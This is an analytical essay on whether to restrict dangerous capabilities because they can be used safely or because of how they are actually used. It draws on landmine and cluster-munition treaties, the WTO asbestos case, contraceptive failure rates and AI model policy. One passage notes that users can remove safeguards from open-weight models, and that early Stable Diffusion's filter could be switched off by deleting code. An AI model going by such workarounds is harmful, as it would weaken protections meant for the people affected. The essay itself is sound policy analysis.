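# Safe in Principle or Safe in Practice: Two Grounds for Deciding Whether to Restrict a Capability

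## The two arguments and how they differ

Some capabilities, such as weapons, surveillance programs, advanced computer chips, and AI models, are both useful and dangerous. Governments have to decide whether to restrict them, and sometimes the companies that make them do too. Two arguments are common. Some people argue that a government should permit a capability because it is possible to use it safely. Others argue that a government should restrict it because of the harm that follows when people actually use it.

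Both arguments appeared in the talks that led to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters many small bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing, and these duds can kill whoever finds them years later. Several manufacturers and governments thought a self-destruct mechanism fixed this problem, and said that in tests fewer than 1% or 2% of their bomblets with the mechanism became duds. They wanted the treaty to ban only bomblets without it. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, studied places in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired the M85, widely seen as the best bomblet of this type, and estimated that around 10% of those fired had become duds.

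The two figures do not contradict each other, because the tests showed that the bomblet could work and the Lebanese sites showed how often it did work in war.

### An existence claim and a claim about an average

*In-principle safety* is the claim that there is a way of using a capability, under stated conditions, that keeps harm acceptably low. Logically this is an existence claim. Let c stand for a way of using the capability (who uses it, with what training and safeguards, and where), let H(c) be the average harm per use in that way, and let t be the most harm per use that society will accept. The claim is then:

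There is at least one c for which H(c) ≤ t.

*Safety in practice* is the level of harm that results from the people who really use a capability, in the conditions they really meet. It depends on a distribution. If p(c) is the share of actual uses that happen in way c, the claim that a capability is too dangerous in practice is:

The sum of p(c) × H(c), over every c, is greater than t.

Both claims can be true at once. Suppose trained crews account for 90% of uses and cause 0.1 units of harm per use, while untrained crews account for the other 10% and cause 30 units per use. Society will accept 1 unit per use. The capability is safe in principle, since trained crews stay far below the limit. But in practice, average harm is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.09 units per use, about three times the limit.

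A capability that is acceptably safe on average must have at least one acceptably safe way of use, because the average risk cannot be lower than the risk of the safest use. The reverse does not follow. In-principle safety is therefore much easier to defend than safety on average. One good demonstration establishes it, and no number of accidents under other conditions refutes it. Opponents can usually concede that a capability is safe in principle without weakening their case. One terrible accident does not establish that the capability is unsafe on average, so they also need to know how many uses went well.

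Neither claim yields a policy without a further premise. Those who would permit the capability must also assume that if a safe way to use it exists, the law should leave it available and deal separately with people who misuse it. Those who would restrict it must assume that the law should respond to the harm that actually occurs, even if this also restricts careful users. These premises do conflict, so the dispute is mostly about which kind of fact should decide policy, and the two sides can still disagree about policy when they agree on every dud rate.

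Much also depends on the *conditions of safe use*, meaning what must hold for the in-principle claim to come true, such as trained users, working safeguards or vetted buyers. Almost any capability is safe in principle if the conditions include a user who never makes a mistake, so it matters whether anyone can bring the conditions about. In the example above, a training programme that cut the untrained share from 10% to 2% would bring average harm down to about 0.7 units, below the limit, and end the disagreement. If no such programme is possible, the trained crews' good record is weak evidence of what would happen if the capability were permitted.

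### Counting the harm

The average tells us about harm per use. For total harm, the number of uses matters as well:

Expected harm = number of uses × share of uses that go wrong × average harm per failure

Three invented cases show how the factors trade off.

| Capability | Uses | Share that go wrong | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and reliable | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
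| Rare and unreliable | 5,000 | 20% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Rare, very reliable, catastrophic when it fails | 5,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The common capability goes wrong at one-twentieth the rate of the unreliable one but still does ten times the harm. King and colleagues make the same point about bomblets, which armies fire in such quantities that even a 1% failure rate would leave very many duds. In the catastrophic case, the problem is instead that a clean early record is weak evidence of safety. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there is about a 60% chance that the first 500 uses all go well.

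Both rates need careful definition. For munitions, the *failure rate* or *dud rate* is the share that do not explode or self-destruct as designed and stay dangerous on the ground. Not every dud injures someone, so harm per failure has to include the chance that somebody disturbs it. The *misuse rate* is the share of uses, users or copies of a capability that people turn to harm, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three is the denominator. For example, 1,000 people might share 20 copies of a program and each use it 100 times. If ten of them, working on four of the copies, each make 50 harmful uses, the misuse rate is 0.5% of uses, 1% of users or 20% of copies. An advocate on either side could truthfully cite whichever figure suits their case.

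The formula also includes all harm involving the capability. Some analysts would count only its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause without it.

### Malfunction, carelessness and misuse

"Going wrong" can mean three things, which debates about safety often fail to distinguish. In a malfunction, the capability fails even though the user has done everything properly. In careless use, someone who means no harm doesn't follow the conditions for safe use, for example by storing shells badly or skipping the training. In deliberate misuse, the user intends the harm, and the capability may work perfectly.

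Writers classify failures and misuse differently. King and colleagues divide bomblet failures into systematic faults, human error or improper use, and environmental factors, including ageing. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as intentional, which excludes accidents and incompetence. A dud rate and a misuse rate in this sense do not overlap, so anyone estimating the total harm from a capability has to add the harm from each source.

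Failures in the environmental category are hard to classify. Bomblets are more likely to fail on soft ground and in thick vegetation. If soldiers will predictably fire them into marshes, it seems fairer to count the duds as malfunctions, even though a manufacturer might say that this is outside normal use. Otherwise, a manufacturer could make almost any product look reliable by defining normal use narrowly enough.

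The sources matter because the remedies differ. A *safeguard* is a feature meant to prevent harm, such as a self-destruct fuze, a refusal trained into an AI model or a filter on its outputs. The fuze addresses malfunction but doesn't stop a commander from shelling a town on purpose. A trained refusal mainly addresses misuse. Unlike faulty fuzes, misusers adapt by looking for a safeguard's weak point or switching to another tool. A failure rate measured on a test range may therefore carry over to later production of the same fuze, although the Lebanese figures are a reason for caution even there. A misuse rate measured under one set of rules may shift as soon as the rules change.

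Intent is also hard to judge from outside. Many of the disputed capabilities are *dual-use*, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, often civilian and military. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks a language model for the most effective ways to hack a network. The person may be a criminal or a security professional looking for vulnerabilities to fix.

### The same distinction in medicine

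Medical researchers have separate words for the two kinds of safety claim. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, attributes the standard definitions to the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness is the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of care. Haynes wrote that almost all clinical trials measured efficacy, because researchers typically chose carefully diagnosed patients who had no other serious illness and were likely to take the treatment as prescribed. A good result in such a trial is evidence for an existence claim, that the treatment can do more good than harm, but does not establish what will happen to patients who have other illnesses or forget to take it.

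Contraception provides the clearest numbers. According to WHO's *Oral contraceptives* (2025), about 1 in 100 women who take the pill correctly becomes pregnant in a year, against 4 to 7 in 100 with typical use. So if everyone took the pill correctly, 3 to 6 of those 4 to 7 pregnancies would not happen. The Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation, explains that the two rates cover different groups. The typical-use rate covers all women who use a method, including those who use it inconsistently or incorrectly, while the perfect-use rate covers only those who use it consistently and correctly.

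*Contraceptive failure in the United States* (2011), a review of first-year failure rates, attributes the size of the gap to how unforgiving a method is of imperfect use and how hard the method is to use perfectly. The progestin-only mini-pill is unforgiving, since WHO warns that taking it more than a few hours late can make it less effective. For a weapon or an AI model, it is likewise worth asking how much goes wrong when a user departs from the instructions and how hard the instructions are to follow.

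The analogy is limited in two ways. A woman who misses a pill bears much of the consequence herself and can weigh both figures before she chooses a method, whereas the farmer who steps on a dud did not choose the risk. Also, the pill's gap between perfect and typical use comes from forgetfulness and error, not from users who set out to do harm. Both differences make the typical-use figure more important for dangerous capabilities than for the pill.

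### Kinds of restriction

There are at least five ways to restrict a capability, though people often argue as if the only options were to ban it or leave it alone. Most of these restrictions are meant to make the conditions for safe use hold more often.

- A total ban forbids everyone to use the capability, and usually to make, keep or sell it as well.
- A design standard permits only versions with certain features.
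- A licence permits an activity once an authority has approved it, often case by case. An *end-use control* allows a sale only to named users or for named purposes, with checks afterwards. Its characteristic weakness is *diversion*, the passing of a controlled item from an approved buyer to one who was not approved.
- Under vetted access, the supplier keeps hold of the capability and lets approved people use it. An AI company can check customers against lists of known scammers, run the model on its own computers and cut off anyone who abuses it.
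- Liability after the fact leaves the capability available and penalises those who cause harm with it, or makes them pay. In the United States, for example, unauthorised access to a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison.

GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a demining centre's edition of the treaty text, sets out the rules on landmines in Amended Protocol II (1996), which combine a design standard with conditions of use. An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand if they destroy and deactivate themselves to a set standard. Otherwise, soldiers must fence, mark and monitor the minefield, and clear it before they leave. Mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance must always meet the self-destruct standard, presumably because an army cannot fence a minefield remotely. The protocol also releases an army from the fencing and clearance duties when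 enemy action forces it out of the area and makes compliance impossible. This exception is reasonable as law, but it means that the conditions of safe use can lapse in the circumstances for which armies lay mines.

The expected-harm formula leaves out the good uses that a restriction stops along with the bad ones. To compare the two, Anderljung and Hazell propose dividing the total harm from misuse by the total value of legitimate use, then multiplying the result by the restriction's "targetedness", roughly how much misuse it prevents relative to the legitimate use it prevents. Suppose misuse does a fifth as much harm as legitimate use does good. A ban that stops everything has a targetedness of 1 and scores 0.2, so the value it destroys is five times the harm it prevents. A filter that stops 80% of misuse and 10% of legitimate use has a targetedness of 8 and scores 1.6, so it is worthwhile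 on these numbers. Anderljung and Hazell think penalties after the fact will often be better targeted than limits on a capability, since a court can look at what a person actually did. They make an exception where the harm is very large or later measures would not work, and give nuclear weapons as an example.

### Weapons, exports and open models

The dispute recurs in three different fields. One is weapons. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty commits its members to stop using, producing, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines, and the mine-clearing charity MAG describes the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as an extension of that commitment to another category of weapon. The mine treaty binds 162 countries, but ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn, citing regional security. The cluster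 munitions convention has 112 full members and 12 further signatories, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), and Lithuania has also left that convention.

Export controls require sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments have applied them to encryption, spyware and, more recently, the chips that train and run AI models. The United States imposed wide-ranging controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. Anderljung and Hazell explain the decision partly by the difficulty of intervening later, because the US government has little say over how the chips are used once they have arrived.

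An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers and companies can adapt such a model without asking its developer, but the developer cannot vet its users or withdraw copies after release. Users can often remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

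## The case for permitting what can be used safely

People who would permit a dangerous capability usually give reasons why the fact that somebody can use it safely should affect the law. Four reasons are common for both weapons and software.

### Why a safe use should count

One reason is fairness to careful users. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that when a government restricts what AI companies may release, it burdens the companies and the public that would have used the product, who are not the people doing the harm. They don't treat this as decisive, but they think a restriction needs a stronger justification if it burdens people who did nothing wrong, and a stronger one still if the government acts on harms that have not yet happened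 or relies on emergency powers. The argument is strongest when there are many innocent users, as with encryption or language models. It is harder to apply to landmines, because the careful user is an army and the person at risk is often a civilian.

A related argument, which supporters sometimes shorten to "regulate the use, not the tool", is that the law should punish the harmful act and leave the tool alone. Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the Oklahoma City bombing with a bill against bomb-making instructions on the internet. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime, so it presumably did not cover a chemistry teacher giving a lesson. This approach depends on the police finding the culprit and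 on a penalty that deters. It also does nothing about malfunction, since there may be no guilty act to punish when a dud kills someone.

Supporters of permission also argue that a ban removes the incentive to build safer versions. If no army may buy landmines, no manufacturer will pay to develop a better self-destruct fuze. This seems right, but a ban still leaves a market for substitutes, and permission alone gives manufacturers little reason to improve their designs. The incentive comes from a buyer or a law that rejects the less safe version. So the argument supports a design standard over a total ban, but it doesn't support having no rules.

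Finally, people who give up a capability may be less safe without it. One example from computer security is automated tools that search software for flaws, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as having been "superhuman" at the job for years. Attackers could download them freely, but so could defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing and paid for much of the tools' development. The tools became a core part of defence. Restricting them to keep them from criminals would probably have made computers less secure. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that, for a time in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

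### The American case for landmines

The United States has published its reasons for keeping landmines twice in recent years, and these statements are the fullest official version of the argument. In January 2020 the first Trump administration cancelled an Obama-era policy that barred American forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. According to the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*, mines let a smaller force delay and steer a larger one and avoid being outflanked, and withholding them "irresponsibly risks American lives". The White House said the President was "unwilling to accept this risk to our troops".

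The department answered the humanitarian worry by pointing to existing safeguards. Every mine in its operational stock would destroy itself after a set period, or deactivate if the self-destruct mechanism failed. Officials estimated a 6 in a million chance that a mine would still be active after that period. They were confident enough in these features to drop the earlier policy's distinction between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, because both kinds had them.

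The Biden administration restored most of the restrictions in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) describes the administration's commitment to follow key provisions of the Mine Ban Treaty everywhere except Korea. On December 2, 2025, Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, reversed the policy again. His Department of War memo (2025) removed all express geographic limits and let combatant commanders, the senior officers in charge of major American commands, decide whether to use mines. It also set interim rules while officials reviewed the policy.

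Hegseth was "confident" that commanders could judge when mines were necessary while limiting the risk to non-combatants. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Mark Esper, then defense secretary, had expressed the same confidence in almost the same words. Hegseth did not say why he was confident. Still, the belief isn't absurd, because combatant commanders have long experience and legal obligations, and they answer to a superior who can remove them.

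The memo also comes close to making the argument about incentives. It lets the military departments buy systems that troops can switch on remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it passes, and says they should look for mines, and alternatives to mines, that would further reduce the risk to civilians. But Hegseth also ordered the forces to destroy existing mines only if they are inoperable or unsafe, which presumably reduces the need to buy better ones.

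Neither statement estimates how many soldiers mines would save. Hegseth ordered a study of the gaps in American capabilities in the same memo that lifted the restrictions, so the study cannot have been the reason for lifting them. The history also does not suggest that giving up mines would be a large loss. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that the United States, which never joined the treaty, had refrained from using anti-personnel mines apart from an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002.

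However, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor test. The 2020 statement was mainly about the opening stages of a war against a large and possibly overwhelming army, which American troops did not face in either country. Mutalov (2024), in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, reports that President Biden approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine, which did face such an army, despite his administration's own policy, because officials thought the mines would help slow the Russian advance. So administrations of both parties have accepted the military argument when the enemy was strong enough. The five European states that left the Mine Ban Treaty also cited their security.

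Amnesty International, by contrast, argued that the 2025 reversal would make the United States and its partners less safe, because it weakens the prohibition that discourages other armies from using mines. Like Hegseth, Amnesty made a claim about safety in its statement without estimating the size of the effect.

### Safety outside the model

The software version of the argument starts from how much information a program has about its user. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it makes little sense to ask whether an AI model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should click. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model has no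 access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also block harmless marketing emails. They compare the effort to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

The same difficulty arises in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary ones about growing cells or handling equipment. It also arises with disinformation, because even a model that never wrote a false sentence could summarise true stories for someone who then adds misleading context.

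Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. They want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user means to do with them. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured has agreed. They still think it is worthwhile for a developer to block all nude images, because innocent users lose much less than they would from a block on all emails. This sensible position makes their thesis less sweeping than the essay's title. A crude safeguard inside the model can be justified if the harm is serious and few innocent people want what it blocks.

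The argument also seems weaker for an AI agent that does a whole job. An agent that writes the email, builds the web page and collects the passwords has most of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. Criminals could split the work into separate requests, but that would take longer and lose some of the benefit of using an agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do harm, is no use for finding out whether people can misuse the model, because they always can. It follows from their thesis that most defences belong downstream, at the places where attackers have to use what the model gives them. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They think this is easier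 than building a model that refuses correctly, since an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the attack itself.

In later work they call this approach resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They proposed it as one of the main defences in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Their essay on government intervention recommends specific measures, such as security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would also help against bioterrorists who don't use AI. They call it brittle to rely on keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them, because that policy depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent, and they estimate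 that publicly available models are a few months behind the most advanced ones.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the same position while expecting AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. They want alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, to be only one part of a broad set of defences. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and argue that it should become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for measures that would still work if every attacker had one.

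### Does the argument prove too much?

If the possibility of safe use were enough to justify permitting something, governments could restrict almost nothing, because almost anything can be used safely by someone. A few laboratories hold the smallpox virus under strict security, but that is no reason to let shops sell it.

Those who favour permission can reply that they always attached conditions to it. The American statements allow only mines that destroy and deactivate themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor want duties for companies that host models. They are defending a capability together with a set of rules, so they can still reject selling smallpox in shops, because no rule could keep it safe there. I think this reply answers the objection in its general form, but supporters now need evidence that somebody can enforce the rules. How good the enforcement must be depends on how much harm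 the capability would do without it.

Suppose that a use which meets the conditions causes s units of harm on average, that a use which breaks them causes u, and that society will accept t, where t lies between the two. Let q be the share of uses that meet the conditions. Average harm is then q × s + (1 − q) × u, and it stays within the limit only if:

q ≥ (u − t) / (u − s)

With the earlier figures for trained and untrained crews (0.1 and 30 units of harm, and a limit of 1), at least 97% of uses must comply. If a non-compliant use causes 1,000 units, the required share rises to 99.9%. An enforcement system good enough for a moderately dangerous tool can therefore be inadequate for a very dangerous one.

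An army is about the best place to enforce conditions on how weapons are used, because it owns the weapons, trains the users, can inspect its stock and can punish disobedience. Even so, what ensures compliance varies a great deal among the conditions in Hegseth's interim policy.

| Condition | What makes it hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mines self-destruct within 30 days and have back-up deactivation | The design of the mine, with checks on the stockpile | The mechanisms may fail |
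| Forces warn civilians of mines that may affect them | Commanders and their units | It lapses if "circumstances do not permit" |
| Forces record minefields and deal with them after the fighting | Commanders and their units | They may not control the ground |
| Commanders use mines only in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances | The commander's own judgment | They notify the secretary only after authorising use |

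The self-destruct rule is the easiest to enforce because it does not depend on anyone's judgment in battle, but it deals mainly with danger after a war. The 2020 statement promised that the safeguards would stop mines from threatening civilians "after a conflict ends". While the mines are active, civilians' safety depends on the warnings and on where the commander places the mines.

This became a practical question in March 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026) reports that four munitions experts identified American anti-tank mines in photographs from a residential area near Shiraz, about three miles from a missile site. Aircraft scatter these mines, and the average minefield measures 650 by 200 metres. Iran's state news agency reported at least one death. A weapons investigator from Amnesty explained that such mines can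 go off when civilians move them, and that the self-destruct feature can make them explode hours or days after they land. In a village, this safeguard shortens the danger but can also injure people.

The evidence from Shiraz is limited. The journalist who took some of the photographs saw four mines and was travelling with Iranian government representatives, and American commanders declined to comment. There was no sign of anti-personnel mines, which the 2022 restrictions covered, so it is unclear whether those restrictions would have prevented the incident. But the interim policy's rules on warnings and precautions also cover anti-tank mines, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone followed them. Human Rights Watch had to ask, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), whether American forces had used mines at all, whether they had warned civilians and what criteria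 governed the decision.

Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) reports that the National Defense Strategy of January 2026 dropped reducing civilian harm as an explicit consideration. This is some evidence that the people responsible for enforcement now give it less priority, though the Pentagon may enforce its rules well out of public view. The case for permitting mines is therefore fairly good on the design conditions, if the mechanisms are reliable in war, but poor on the conditions that rest on trust.

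For AI, enforcement depends on who runs the model and on whether the downstream defences exist. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that developers published too little to show how well they were catching misuse of the models they host, and this monitoring does not cover copies that people run themselves. Email scanners have worked for decades, but many of the other defences are still proposals, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's efforts at resilience have been "underwhelming". They blame a political system with too many veto points, and suggest that this is partly why restrictions on AI companies look attractive. But their plan depends on the government doing what it has so far failed to do, so it is open to the objection they raise against restrictions, that it would work only under conditions nobody has brought about.

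Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, agrees with much of the case against restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that long-term limits on access would be invasive and would fail, because the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. A task that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good home computer a couple of years later. Opponents of restriction often stop there, but Toner objects that this "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem". If terrorists will soon have the capability, someone has to prepare for it.

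Toner proposes treating the gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which to build defences. Toner supports modest delays in release to lengthen the buffer, and wants governments to use the time to strengthen infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and monitor disease. On this view, whether it is acceptable to let a capability spread depends on when it spreads as well as on the rules. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

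## The case for restricting on the record of use

People who want to restrict a capability because of its record argue that a safe way of using it protects people only when users follow it. If soldiers are supposed to fence a minefield and seldom do, the rule doesn't protect the farmer next door.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the unfairness to innocent users who lose a tool because other people misuse it. Supporters of restricting on the record of use can reply that the people a dangerous tool injures are often innocent too, and had no say in how anyone used it. Ahmed and Abeel (2026), in *The humanitarian case for universalizing the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, describe an Afghan boy who lost a leg in 2023 when a leftover bomblet exploded in the field where he was gathering fodder, killing his nine-year-old brother. Any military benefit from the weapon had gone to someone else.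 This argument is weaker when a country mines its own territory with its voters' support, since many of the people at risk then also gain some protection and have some say.

Finally, a long record may predict harm better than a specification does, because it includes the tired and badly trained users whom a test leaves out. But the record describes past use, so it is a good guide only if future users and conditions are similar. Most objections to this view are about whether they will be.

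### Landmines before the 1997 treaty

In January 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held a meeting of national military experts, who all agreed that their own forces used mines legitimately and responsibly. They blamed the world's landmine problem mainly on irregular forces in civil wars. The ICRC publicly supported a total ban the next month, and later commissioned a study to check the military claims.

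Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, wrote most of the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996). He reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found few instances in which either professional armies or insurgents had used anti-personnel mines as international law or their own doctrine required. In the Korean War, Australian troops suffered five casualties in a minefield that their Canadian allies had neither marked nor recorded. In the 1970s, Rhodesia laid a 359 km minefield against guerrillas but stopped keeping it under observation and fire after a few months. Local people later removed the fences and warning signs around the country's minefields. Between 1980 and the mid-1990s, the mines killed more than 66 people and maimed about 400.

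The wars between India and Pakistan were an almost unique exception. Both armies mapped their minefields carefully, handed over the maps and removed the mines soon after the fighting, and civilian casualties were reportedly negligible. So the in-principle claim about mines is true, and two real armies have demonstrated it. The officers who endorsed the study's conclusions listed the conditions under which this kind of use had occurred:

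- Both sides were disciplined professional armies in a short international war.
- The front was fairly static, and mines were not a major part of the fighting.
- The armies had the time and resources to mark and maintain the minefields.
- The land was valuable enough for someone to want it cleared, and the parties had the money and political will to clear it promptly.

A government can meet some of these conditions by improving its army, for example by training engineers to keep good maps, but it can't ensure that a war will be short.

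*Anti-personnel mines* (Droege and Brehm, 2025) gives the ICRC's account of why the treaty banned these mines instead of adding another set of rules. The existing rules on the conduct of war had not prevented the suffering mines caused, so a comprehensive ban seemed the only effective solution. The ban includes self-destructing mines, which states had already discussed at length. Members promised "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, so a member cannot justify using them by claiming self-defence.

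This reasoning has a gap, because the rules that had failed were weak. The 1980 protocol on mines did not apply to civil wars, where most mine use took place, and only 57 states had joined its parent convention by the end of 1995. Governments agreed much stricter rules in 1996, but these did not come into force until 1998, a year after the ban. Nobody could therefore tell from the record how armies would have behaved under better rules, although Blagden's conditions are a reason to doubt that better rules would have been enough.

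### "Unacceptable harm to civilians"

The campaign against cluster munitions had to deal with the argument for safer versions from the start. In the Oslo Declaration of February 2007, a group of governments promised a treaty to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase could describe all cluster munitions or only some of them. The narrower reading fitted the policies of several governments, which, according to the ICRC's *Cluster munition treaty factsheet*, had adopted or were planning rules to acquire or use only highly reliable types, or types with self-destruct or self-neutralising features.

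According to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, no state was really defending bomblets without self-destruct mechanisms by the time of the negotiations. The argument was over whether to exempt newer types, such as those with a failure rate below 1%, and the M85 findings by King and colleagues counted heavily against an exemption.

The final treaty still contains a design standard. Its definition of a cluster munition excludes any weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Negotiators accepted the idea of a safer design, but instead of a dud percentage that manufacturers measure in tests, they chose features that an inspector can check and that limit the number of duds. Weapons of this kind had little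 combat record in 2008, so the exemption seems to rest on in-principle safety.

The ICRC's current case rests on more than duds. Ahmed and Abeel point out that cluster munitions also endanger civilians during the attack, because they scatter bomblets over a wide area, and that several international courts and commissions have found particular uses in populated places unlawful. Even a fuze that always worked would not reduce the danger during the attack. The danger afterwards dates back at least to the Second World War, when German aircraft dropped such weapons on the English port of Grimsby and three quarters of the 61 casualties came after the raid.

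### Asbestos and "controlled use"

In 2000 and 2001 the World Trade Organization had to decide whether a safe way of using a product made banning it unnecessary. France had banned asbestos from January 1, 1997, with temporary exceptions where no safer material could do the job. Canada, which exported chrysotile asbestos, complained. Under WTO rules, a country can justify a trade restriction as "necessary" to protect human life or health, but not if it could reasonably be expected to use a less restrictive measure instead.

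Canada said that France could allow controlled use of chrysotile asbestos instead of banning it. Workers would use special tools and dense, pre-cut products, protect their airways and decontaminate their equipment and clothes. Canada argued that the cancers France was worried about came mostly from past uses, often of crumbly materials containing amphiboles, a more dangerous group of asbestos fibres. In modern products, cement holds the chrysotile in place. Canada cited American figures that put the average exposure of people handling asbestos-cement sheets under such controls at about 0.007 fibres per millilitre of air. France's limit before the ban had been 0.1. Brazil supported Canada and told the WTO that the ban could do nothing for people who were already ill.

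The European Communities, defending the French decree, replied that the danger had moved from mines and factories to the people who later cut and drill asbestos products. They cited a roofer who repaired asbestos-cement sheeting with a grinder, in the open air, and was exposed to a peak of 41 fibres per millilitre. One cannot compare a peak directly with an average, but the two figures are so far apart mainly because only one of the workers was following the controls. Hundreds of thousands of people worked in the French building industry, and the European Communities said there was no reasonable way to control what they all did once asbestos was on the market.

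The WTO panel that heard the case said that one should not judge "theoretically or in absolute terms" whether an alternative is "reasonably available". But it also said that France could not reject a measure merely because it was harder to administer than a ban, since a rich country with specialised labour inspectors should be prepared to spend money on enforcement. This seems a fair test for any dispute about conditions of safe use, because it is based on what a competent government could achieve if it tried. That standard is more demanding than current practice and more realistic than what is possible in theory.

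The panel accepted that controlled use might work in mining and manufacturing, and in removing and destroying old material. On building sites it would be very difficult, because workers move between many sites and some are poorly trained. It was even less feasible for people doing repairs at home, who work outside any system of inspection. Asbestos cement also stays in a building for decades, so nobody can guarantee who will eventually cut it. The panel concluded that controlled use was "neither effective nor reasonably available", at least for building workers and home repairers. It added that success in other sectors was irrelevant, because the product could end up in people's houses.

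The evidence was indirect. The experts who advised the panel confirmed that nobody had specifically studied chrysotile and building workers. They relied on exposure measurements, studies of other groups such as textile workers in Charleston, and their knowledge of how building sites operate. The inference was still strong, because Canada accepted that chrysotile causes lung cancer and the experts had found no level of exposure known to be safe from cancer.

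Canada appealed, arguing that France could rule out an alternative only if it was impossible to implement. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this in *European Communities* (2001). It held that the decision also depends on how far the alternative would achieve the country's aim and how important that aim is. France had decided to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and every WTO member may choose its own level of health protection. Controlled use would have left some of the risk, so it was not an alternative to the ban.

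The Appellate Body also reversed the panel's findings that chrysotile and its substitutes were "like products" and that France had therefore discriminated against Canada. So France no longer needed the health exception, but the Appellate Body upheld the panel's reasoning on it anyway.

The ruling clearly supports judging conditions of use by whether people will follow them, but the result depended a good deal on the level of protection France chose. Because France would accept almost no harm, the judges did not have to estimate how many users would be careless. A country willing to accept more risk could have chosen differently. edie's *WTO upholds French asbestos ban* reports that Canada's natural resources minister said after the ruling that his country achieved the same protection through controlled use. France's ban was also easier to defend because substitutes existed that the experts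 thought less dangerous than chrysotile.

The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, complained that the panel had heard nothing about Asia, Africa and Latin America, where it said uncontrolled use was the norm. It believed that Canada's case was really about these markets, because Canada did not expect to sell much asbestos to France even if it won. If controlled use was unreliable in French buildings, it was presumably less reliable in countries with fewer inspectors.

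### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

A law can also account for people's likely behaviour without banning the product. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 9, the company that provides the system must assess the risks of both its intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". As adopted in 2024, the Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

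The provider must then remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, and address the rest through other controls, information and training, until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also consider what it learns from monitoring the system after sale. Here the record of use leads to a change in the product before anyone considers taking it off the market.

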